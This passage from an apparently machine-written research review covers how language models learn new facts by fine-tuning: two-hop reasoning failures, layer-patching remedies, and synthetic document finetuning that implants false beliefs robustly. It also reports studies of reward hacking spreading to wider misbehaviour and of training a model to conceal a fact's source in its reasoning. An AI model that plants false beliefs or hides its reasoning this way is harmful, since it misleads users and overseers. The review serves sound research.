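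The lags in the table are approximate because T_mem is an average over all the chaining runs, while T_gen is an average over only the runs in which the held-out question became reliably answerable. If the facts that became usable were also the ones the model memorised early, the true lag is longer than the one in the table. The cut-off also excludes the slowest successes from the average lag. A question needs ten correct epochs in a row to have a T_gen, so one that became answerable only after epoch 21 can count towards the accuracy at epoch 30 but not towards the lag.

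People who update a model usually add many facts at once, so Dai and colleagues also trained on 1,000 facts together for 50 epochs. Qwen2.5-7B then recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the chaining questions correctly. Across both fields and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, recall was at least 97.4% and chaining accuracy was between 4.6% and 18.2%. Chaining accuracy still fell far short of recall with larger models or fewer facts, though a model trained on only ten facts answered two of its five chaining questions correctly.

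### Self-patching

Low chaining accuracy could mean that the model has stored the facts in a form that only the training questions can retrieve. To look for a usable form, Dai and colleagues adapted activation patching, a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones affect the answer. Patching normally needs a run that succeeds, to supply the activations. Their version, self-patching, copies the model's own activations between layers, so it also works on questions that the model always gets wrong. For the question about embryos, it works as follows:

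1. Run the model on the question and save the activations at the word "embryo" after one layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the model on the same question again, and after another layer, say layer 12, replace the activations at "embryo" with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and score the answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of source and target layers.

The scores form a square map with one cell for each pair of source and target layers. On the diagonal, the source and target are the same layer, so those cells show the unaltered model. Before the model has memorised the facts, patching almost never helps. Around T_mem, some patches off the diagonal begin to produce the right answer, although the model still fails unaided. The region of successful cells grows from there. The model can answer unaided only once this region reaches the diagonal, which does not happen in every run.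 Among runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch already produced the right answer at T_mem in 73% of runs with Llama 3.1 8B and 63% with Qwen2.5-7B, while the unaltered models were right in only 12% and 5%.

Dai and colleagues attribute the halt to the training signal running out. If the model gives probability p to the correct answer token, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Since the training set contains only recall questions, the weights almost stop changing once the model is nearly certain of those answers, whether or not it can use the facts. This could also explain why there is a lag, since a model can answer correctly with p at 0.6, which leaves some signal to keep changing the weights after recall first succeeds.

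At the end of the 1,000-fact runs, self-patching raised Qwen2.5-7B's chaining accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4%. The 50.4% is an upper bound, because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and picking that pair requires knowing the answer. The model has 28 layers, so there are 784 pairs to try per question. If each try had an independent 0.1% chance of being right by luck, 54% of questions would count as solved. The tries are far from independent, since neighbouring layers hold similar activations, but a search this wide still needs a control for lucky answers.

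The table compares chaining accuracy on the biomedical facts, in per cent, for self-patching, written reasoning and patches from an unrelated question.

| Model | Unaided | Written reasoning | Best patch from an unrelated question | Best patch from the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

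The unrelated patches help much less, but that control copied each activation only into the layer it came from, so it had 28 chances per question instead of 784. The location of the successful patches is better evidence against luck. Across the whole set of questions, the most useful patches copied activations from early or late layers into middle layers. Activations from the matching recall question produced nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.80 across pairs of layers). The model therefore does seem to store something usable that its middle layers don't receive, which Dai and colleagues call knowledge–circuit misalignment. The useful early layers are surprising if the only problem is "hopping too late", because in those cases the information was present well before the model needed it.

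In the 7B model, written reasoning recovered about 70% of the same improvement without requiring the answer in advance. It is the more practical tool for someone who only wants correct answers from a model of that size.

### Training the middle layers to match later ones

If the middle layers lack what later layers hold, training could bring the two together. Layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD) adds a second term to the loss, which Dai and colleagues compute on the ordinary recall questions:

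L = L_recall + λ × average of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖².

Here h_mid and h_late are the activations halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, taken at the tokens of the entity's name in the question, and the average runs over those tokens. The method treats h_late as fixed, so the extra term changes only the layers up to the middle one. Unlike the loss on recall questions, this term doesn't shrink just because the model has memorised the answers. LRSD uses no chaining questions, and the finished model runs without patches.

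With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. It rose less in Llama 3.2, from 8.9% to 10.6% in the 1B model and from 13.2% to 15.7% in the 3B model. Recall stayed at about 98%. The method beat plain fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons that used the same model and random seed. Dai and colleagues chose the pair of layers by its chaining score on Qwen2.5-3B, so the other three models are a fairer test.

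Applying the extra term to the tokens just before the entity's name had no effect, as the proposed explanation predicts. But in Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 worked about as well as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 (15.9% and 15.3%), so the benefit doesn't depend on copying from late layers to earlier ones. Even the best result left more than 80% of chaining questions answered incorrectly.

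### The two-hop curse and a different remedy

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, had already found a more complete version of this failure. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings of each question. They then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. On the remaining 243 pairs, the models recalled both facts and usually combined them correctly when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues called this the two-hop curse, where a hop is one step from fact to fact.

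Storing the facts in the wrong order of layers cannot be the whole cause. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be near 50%. When Balesni and colleagues forced the right order, by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, accuracy stayed near chance.

The curse was weaker when the model had learned the second fact in pretraining. Models that learned a fictional person's favourite programming language correctly answered questions such as who created that language about 20% of the time. Balesni and colleagues suggested that the problem is how the model represents the middle entity, or bridge. When the model learns whom Russ married, it learns activations that produce the word "Hay". To look up where Hay was born, it needs activations like those it has when it processes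 the name "Hay" in a text, and these may be different.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea with MQuAKE questions in which the first fact is new and the second is old. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and the question would ask for the head of state of that person's country. Shi took the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" and compared them with the original model's activations at the new country's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and at the old country's name in the same sentence. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase's activations were closer to those for the new entity than to those for the old one in 23% of questions before training and in only 38% afterwards, although the fine-tuned model could state nearly all the new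 facts.

Correcting the bridge entity in the model's activations restored many of the answers. When Shi replaced the activations at the end of the phrase with those for the new entity, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. When the inserted activations were for the old entity or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20%.

His remedy, LEGIBLE, trains the model to make this correction itself. It adds a term to the ordinary loss,

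L_read = ‖h(phrase) − e(Japan)‖² / ‖e(Japan)‖²,

where h(phrase) is the trained model's activation at the end of the phrase, and e(Japan) is the original model's activation for the name, both at the same layer. Another term of the same form keeps the phrases for three other people's countries where they were. LEGIBLE needs no two-hop questions for training.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 213 two-hop questions. The last column gives the share of related facts (same relation, different subject) that Qwen2.5-7B still got right. CaKE is an earlier method that adds reasoning exercises for each new fact.

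| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Related facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| LRSD | 23 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 66 |

With LEGIBLE, models combined a new fact with an old one more often than they combined two facts from pretraining. The default scoring accepts answers that also name the wrong entity. Stricter scoring lowered LEGIBLE to 45–53% and plain fine-tuning to 11–21%. On the programming-language questions from Balesni and colleagues, LEGIBLE scored 49% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 17% for plain fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the bridge.

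After an edit with LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B still gave wrong answers for a third of the related facts it had previously gotten right. LEGIBLE also requires the original model to have a good representation of the bridge entity, which serves as the target. The model has one for Japan but might not have one for a company founded last week.

### News in the prompt and news in the weights

Two-hop questions test only a narrow kind of use. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) contains 75 plausible news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, with five multiple-choice questions on the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more usually answered well when the news was in the prompt, but they did poorly after ordinary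 fine-tuning on the same news.

To narrow this difference, Park and colleagues had each model write its own training data. The model wrote questions about a news item and answered them in a separate conversation with the item in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers, without the news item. After this training, larger models were almost as accurate on mathematics and coding as when the item was in the prompt, but not on the other topics.

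When Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer in the training text, the models learned almost nothing. They call this contextual shadowing. It fits how the loss works, because with the news in context the model already gives the answer a probability close to 1, so the weights hardly change. They also found that as models learned the news through training, they often became worse at using it when it appeared in the prompt, though longer training often reversed this.

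In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of varied training text. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold, using either a single repeated statement or 24 varied examples. A lenient grader accepted any answer that stated the fact, while a strict one required the correct conclusion. With repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points above strict ones, so models often stated the fact without applying it. With varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as many steps did not improve scores on questions that required using the fact.

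Varied examples also helped models retain older facts. After learning twenty facts one at a time, models answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if the training had used repetition, and 46% if it had used varied examples. Repetition also changed the weights more, which may partly explain the difference. O'Neill and colleagues found that even when a model could no longer answer any question about a fact, it usually still gave the original statement a much higher probability than before it learned the fact. A median of 69% of the initial gain in log-probability remained.

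Real updates are usually reported in articles, and questions that depend on an update often don't mention it. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, built the Knowledge Update Playground to test models under these conditions. It contains fictitious updates about 1,000 real companies, people and other entities, with five invented news articles for each, mixed with real news. For example, a model reads that the clothing chain H&M has left Russia. A direct question is about H&M, and an indirect one is about where to shop in Moscow.

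Li and Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the articles with three methods. They tested the models on 60 indirect questions about updates for which both models could already answer direct questions. Only 0.3% to 3.0% of the answers reflected the new fact, and five of the six combinations of model and method were below 2%. These low rates slightly overstate the failure, because a good list of shops in Moscow could simply omit H&M, and such an answer counts as neither old nor new. The share of answers that still relied on the old fact is a clearer measure, and it ranged from 78% to 85%.

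Putting the right articles in the prompt raised the share of up-to-date answers to 69.6%, but 25.5% still reflected the old fact. So some answers would probably stay outdated even if training worked as well as prompting. When an ordinary search chose the articles instead, only 16.8% of answers were up to date, probably because the questions don't name the entity to search for.

Li and Goyal's own method puts a passage stating what the model already knows about an entity before each new article. It improved direct recall but barely affected performance on the indirect questions. It doesn't cause contextual shadowing, presumably because the passage doesn't reveal the new fact.

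### Whether the explanations compete

Dai and colleagues say that usable information is in the wrong layers, while Shi says that fine-tuning gives the bridge the wrong form. Both found that the middle layers lack something needed to answer the question, and that inserting suitable activations restores many answers. Both accounts could be true if fine-tuning produces a usable form in some layers but not in the layers where it is needed for the second step.

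They disagree about what to put there. LRSD uses the model's own later activations, which may be better suited to producing a word than to looking up another fact. Shi tested this by changing only the target in LEGIBLE. When he pulled the bridge towards the output vector for the new entity's name, accuracy was 22% to 23%, compared with 62% to 71% for the activations from the neutral sentence. This supports his account for the questions he used. However, his low scores for LRSD do not refute the gains Dai and colleagues report, because the tasks differ. Shi taught one edit at a time, and the model already knew the second fact, whereas Dai and colleagues taught 1,000 facts together, and both steps of each chain were new.

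Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented symbols. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as a second step in other training questions. They never did so if the second fact had appeared only by itself, even when they represented the bridge correctly. For such facts, the upper layers had learned only to output a finished answer, not to use the bridge to look up a fact. If large models behave the same way, correcting the bridge will help less when the second fact is new too. This would also explain why Balesni and colleagues found some success with one new fact and none with two.

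Two remedies help small models answer two-hop questions by linking the first step to the second. Zhang and colleagues ran the same layers twice with shared weights, so that the lookup learned for the first step was available for the second, and their models could then answer all types of two-hop question. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, which ties its form as an output to its form as an input. This was enough for models to answer two-hop questions in synthetic settings. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, self-patching from a late layer to a middle one runs some layers twice, so part of its benefit may come from the extra computation.

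Li and Goyal propose another cause, which is that the old fact survives training and competes with the new one. This can't explain the results of Dai and colleagues, whose models had no old answer to most of the questions. It does fit the Playground and some of Shi's examples. In one, a model trained on the new fact that gelato comes from Portugal still named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. Old facts add to the problem when an update replaces something, but a model can fail to use a new fact even when there is no old one.

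Studies disagree most about whether practice questions help. Practice questions helped greatly in *New News*, as did varied examples in O'Neill and colleagues' work. Yet Shi found no clear gain from CaKE's exercises over plain fine-tuning, and Balesni and colleagues found that 450 worked pairs did not overcome the two-hop curse. The most likely reason is that the successful tests usually named the new item in the question, as with addiplication or Zorvathine, and asked the model to apply what it had learned. A two-hop question requires the model to work out the bridge entity internally and then use it to find another fact, and practice in stating or applying a fact does not seem to train that step.

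## Implanting a false belief with synthetic documents

Li and Goyal's models were given five articles about each update and almost never used the update when answering indirect questions. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on tens of thousands of documents about a single fact, so it is a much stronger attempt to change every readout at once. Researchers usually test it with false facts. The model normally has the true version already, so it is easier to tell which version each readout reflects.

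### From one description to 40,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the false fact is true. One of their false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, so it can answer questions that a bare knowledge edit leaves open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for instance, the description could specify whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

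A language model then lists types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, proposes ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per fact. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a fixed marker that the model received as input but was not trained to produce. Without the web pages and the marker, models often brought up the implanted fact where it did not belong. One model with a false belief about the drug Relyvrio, for example, mentioned it in advice about careers in healthcare policy.

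The 24 false facts fell into four groups by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had learned before its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends).

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
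| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two methods that require fewer resources. For prompting, Anthropic's Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they split the description into single claims and applied AlphaEdit.

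### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measure it by how broadly the fact generalizes, how robust it is and how the model represents it internally.

Generality is whether the model uses the implanted fact in tasks that do not mention it. For the baking temperature, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and explaining safety rules in commercial bakeries. The tasks least directly related to the fact were Fermi estimates, rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. One asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the scores left out ambiguous answers.

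SDF and prompting did well on these tasks, except on some egregious facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. In one case, the implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, and the task was to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The SDF model based its answer on the invented research behind this effect, while the AlphaEdit model didn't mention the effect.

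Robustness is whether the belief survives challenge. The researchers told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, but SDF models usually kept it unless it was egregiously false. Longer reasoning made little difference. When a Qwen3-32B model with an implanted belief wrote up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning, it rarely changed its position.

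Even after a model was trained on 40,000 synthetic documents, two tests of the same belief could give different results. The model taught a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A coherent reasoner warned that its recent training included a falsehood should become less sure of a surprising belief. These tests therefore measure how firmly a model holds a belief, not whether it updates correctly. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true fact, SDF models often returned to the truth. But a search that returned the false account moved the original model about as far toward the false belief. Since these models also give way to authoritative sources that contradict their genuine knowledge, the SDF models' return to the truth does not show that the implanted belief was shallow.

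To examine internal representations, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements about ordinary topics, then tested whether it classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false. It usually did after both SDF and prompting, again except for the most egregious false facts. So even when a prompted model used a false fact in distant tasks and the probe classified that fact as true, the model could still drop it when challenged.

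A stricter test looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one Llama 3.1 8B model and also used 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The implanted truths made the probe less likely to merely detect synthetic training text. The probe still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

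The model did not necessarily disbelieve the facts that the probe identified. The probe's direction overlapped with features for hypothetical scenarios and for what is normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have picked up their style.

### Which facts and documents work

A fact is easier to implant if the model already finds it plausible. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model a choice between the true and false versions and recorded the probability of the false one. Across the 24 facts, that probability explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief after SDF. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted much less. Events after the cutoff are a weak test of SDF, because the original model often already favoured the false version.

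The false belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Further documents helped most when the false fact was egregious. Repeating a small set of documents was not enough. For a false claim about comments in computer code, belief on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers replaced the 40,000 documents with 2,000 and trained for the same number of steps.

To find out which features of the documents mattered, they started with drafts that contradicted the description, mentioned the fact only vaguely and left in placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Revising the drafts to agree with the description, or to support the fact more directly, raised belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or absent. Varying the documents more had little effect on answers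 to direct questions but greatly improved performance on distant tasks. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar pattern with only 24 examples per fact.

Even warning at the top of every document that its contents were false reduced belief only in egregious facts. The models could recognise the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but it hardly affected what they learned. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations whose system prompt told it to act as if the fact were true. When they removed the prompt, the model didn't hold the belief. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

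Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a related split in Qwen3.6-27B. For each of 12 recent facts, they generated one set of training data with an instruction to assert a false outcome, and another with a description of a world where that outcome was true. They removed the instruction and the description before training. All the models then stated the false outcome, so the researchers used a probe to compute how far the truth still outranked it:

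margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation on unrelated prompts.

A positive margin means the probe still scores the true version higher. Data generated from the description brought the margin below zero for most facts, while data generated from the instruction left it higher. Models with a larger margin gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.96 for the instructed data, excluding one outlier). The probe therefore gave information about the models' behaviour that their stated conclusions did not.

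### One model for any false fact

Standard SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) instead trains one model to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its system prompt, a method called prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training example has a fact in the tag followed by a document that assumes it, and the loss covers only the document. By training on many facts, the model learns to continue as if the contents of the tag were true. The training also includes true facts in the tag and ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, to keep the model's other answers the same.

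The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about facts absent from training, Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each fact had 100 documents, so the total number of documents rose too. But in a separate test with 40 training facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32, so the variety of facts probably mattered more than the amount of text. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but still rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

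The belief rate depends on both whether the model uses a fact and whether it names the source. In the test with 40 training facts, the untrained model acted on the fact in 30% of answers, but in only 8% did it act on the fact without citing the prompt. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without mentioning the source. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag. A model that cites the prompt may still believe the fact, since people also cite sources for things they believe. But the training aimed to make the model treat the fact as something it already knew, and citing the prompt shows that it doesn't.

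The prompt-conditioned model resisted challenges less than models trained with standard SDF. In one test, a user asked the model to reconsider, then claimed that authoritative references contradicted it. On a set of 80 facts, the prompt-conditioned model still asserted the false fact after both rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. On the facts for which the researchers had also trained separate SDF models, those models resisted more often. This is probably because the prompt-conditioned model has only one sentence in its prompt supporting the false fact, whereas the SDF models learned it in their weights from thousands of documents.

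### Words for falsehood inside the model

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally treated the tagged fact as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a middle layer into the words they make more likely later on. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in a set of inputs change a set of outputs. For each layer, the lens uses one matrix J to estimate how that layer's activations h affect those of the final layer. The token scores are then

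scores = U · norm(Jh),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling of its final activations, and U is the matrix that converts them into a score for each token. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. The table gives the average count per position over layers 16 to 28, from the end of the tag to the start of the user's message.

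| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Standard SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Standard SDF | A false fact implanted in another model | 0.324 |

The prompt-conditioned model therefore gave almost the same reading for false and true facts. The result was the same with a new lens for each trained model, a check on whether fine-tuning had changed the activations too much for the original model's lens to work.

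Other checks make the low reading less convincing as evidence of belief. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the change was a general loss of sensitivity to falsehood. Across the 80 facts, the reading did not predict which ones the prompt-conditioned model would defend (a correlation of 0.03), possibly because nearly all of that model's readings were close to zero. The lens shows which words an activation makes more likely, so training on documents that never express doubt could make words like "false" less likely without making the model treat the statement as true.

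Standard SDF also made models more likely to call invented things real than prompt-conditioned training did. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real or fictional. The average probability of "real" was 0.008 in the original model, 0.116 after prompt-conditioned training and 0.343 after standard SDF. Some of what looks like deep belief in one fact may therefore be a greater readiness to accept unfamiliar claims.

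### Training against a measure

To stop the model from citing the tag, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. When the tag contained a false fact, they rewarded answers that acted on the fact and never mentioned the source, even in the written reasoning. This raised the belief rate to the level of standard SDF on some tests. In the test with 80 facts, the model held out against both rebuttals in 55% of conversations, up from 47%.

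Training rewarded almost the same thing that the belief rate measures, so the higher rate is weaker evidence of belief. Suppose that, before this training, 80% of answers based on a real belief leave out the source, as do 10% of answers that merely follow the prompt. Leaving out the source then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of belief. If training rewards the omission until both kinds of answer always leave out the source, the belief rate rises even if no belief has changed. The ratio falls to 1, so the omission is no longer evidence of belief.

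Some of their early runs did produce such empty high scores. With a higher learning rate, the model wrote almost no reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. Testing on other kinds of question, as Sutradhar and Roger did, reduces the problem, but a habit of not mentioning the prompt can carry over to those questions too. The lens reading was not part of the reward, so the problem affects it less directly.

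### What agreement between readouts can establish

Agreement across tests can rule out specific alternatives to belief. A model that merely repeats a sentence would fail the Fermi estimates, and one that merely follows its prompt would tend to abandon the claim when challenged. If an implanted fact and a genuine one of similar plausibility give the same results on every test, those tests provide as much reason to say that the model believes the implanted fact as the genuine one.

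Agreement between readouts is less informative when they share a weakness. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, acknowledge that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. But their results show that probes do not simply follow what a model says. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and it adopted their identities in 98% of answers. On a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, the probe scores for falsehoods those figures would have believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged on these falsehoods, the model defended them only 14% of the time. Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts had a larger effect on their probe, perhaps because the prompts presented a claim as fact and not as a character's opinion.

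A probe can also be accurate on one kind of statement and wrong on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that were nearly perfect on simple affirmative statements but reversed true and false on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. The problem disappeared in middle layers, where Slocum and colleagues placed their probes, so it probably did not affect their results. Still, a high score on ordinary facts doesn't guarantee that a probe works on implanted ones.

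Role-play is harder to rule out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief, so knowing what the documents say is not enough to show that the model believes it. A model might also apply the implanted fact only in contexts that resemble the tests. Researchers also need to check related beliefs. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, SDF shifted a 3-billion-parameter model's probe readings for related beliefs in the expected direction, but also shifted those for unrelated beliefs. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones did not always update.

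Further training can reveal a difference that all these tests miss. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to earn credit without solving the task. Models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in other ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates.

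After training on the documents, the model still misbehaved in other ways once it learned to reward hack, which should not have happened if the new belief had replaced the old association. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. A similar message in the prompt during the same training did prevent the wider misbehaviour. SDF could create a new association, however. Documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences led models to reason that way more often once they had learned to hack. The experiments used one model and one training environment, and the implanted belief was about acceptable behaviour, so the result may not extend to plain facts such as a baking temperature.

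## Learning a coin's bias from a record or from a summary

A formula gives the one correct probability of heads after any series of coin tosses, and how much further tosses should change it. There is no such formula for how firmly a model should hold an implanted fact. Li and colleagues used coin tosses to test nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They found that the same tosses, written in two forms, can lead a model to the same estimate at first but to different estimates after more tosses.

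### One set of tosses, two forms and two readouts

Each prompt describes a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of heads. The evidence is either a record, which lists every toss in order as H or T, or a summary, which gives only the totals, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. The order of independent tosses carries no information about the coin, so both forms should produce the same belief. Other prompts give the probability of heads, either as a report from a source or as an instruction to assume it.

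Li and colleagues used two readouts. The continuation is the probability the model gives to H rather than T after the words "Next outcome:". The estimate is the probability the model states when asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads is on the next toss. Both questions have the same correct answer. The researchers ran the six models with up to 32 billion parameters on their own hardware, so they could get both readouts. They used the three largest models through an online service and had only the estimates for those.

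An observer who starts by treating every bias as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give heads on the next toss a probability of

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

After 48 heads in 64 tosses, this is 49/66, or 0.742. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, it falls to 53/82, or 0.646.

### Content and weight

The same prediction p can rest on different amounts of evidence. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. Li and colleagues therefore separate a belief's content, its current prediction, from its weight, the number of new observations it counts as.

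To measure the weight, they vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence (π) and in m new tosses (κ), and fit a straight-line formula to the model's readout after the new tosses:

p_post = c + aπ + Sκ.

The slope a is how strongly the readout still depends on the old evidence, S is how strongly it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant that absorbs the pull of the prior. The weight is then

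w = m · a / S.

For the ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82. The old evidence counts four times as much as the new, so w is 16 × 4 = 64, the true number of old tosses. If a model's a and S are equal, w is 16, meaning the 64 old tosses count as only 16.

Suppose a model has the right proportion, 0.75, but gives the 64 tosses the weight of w tosses. Its prediction after the 16 new tosses is then (0.75w + 5) / (w + 18). The table shows this prediction at the true weight of 64 and at two weights that Li and colleagues measured.

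| Weight given to the 64 tosses | Prediction before the new tosses | Prediction after 4 heads in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 151 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A test that only looked at the first prediction would find almost no difference between these three models.

Tracking predictions over many tosses doesn't determine the weight w either. *BayesBench* (2026) tracked models' predictions through 100 tosses and found that they usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to the middle, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. The scale of the readout alone could cause either error, and that scale cancels out in w.

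### Which readout takes in the evidence

Before any new tosses arrive, the slope of a readout on the proportion of heads measures how closely the readout follows the evidence. A slope of 1 means the readout changes as much as the proportion does, and a slope of 0 means it does not change with the proportion at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses gave a slope of 0.74 for the continuation and 0.02 for the estimate of the next 100 tosses. Changing the record from 25% to 75% heads would therefore raise the continuation by 0.37 and the estimate by 0.01. When a source reported a probability instead, the slope was 0.01 for the continuation and 0.99 for the estimate. A summary gave a slope of 0.51 for the estimate.

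The split was less clear in the other two small models. Qwen3-8B's estimate followed a summary almost perfectly (1.01) and a record weakly (0.20), but its continuation responded to both (0.35 and 0.45). Gemma-3-12B's estimate followed a summary of 64 tosses no better than a record (0.31 and 0.32), and its continuation moved in the opposite direction from new evidence, so Li and colleagues couldn't use it to measure weight.

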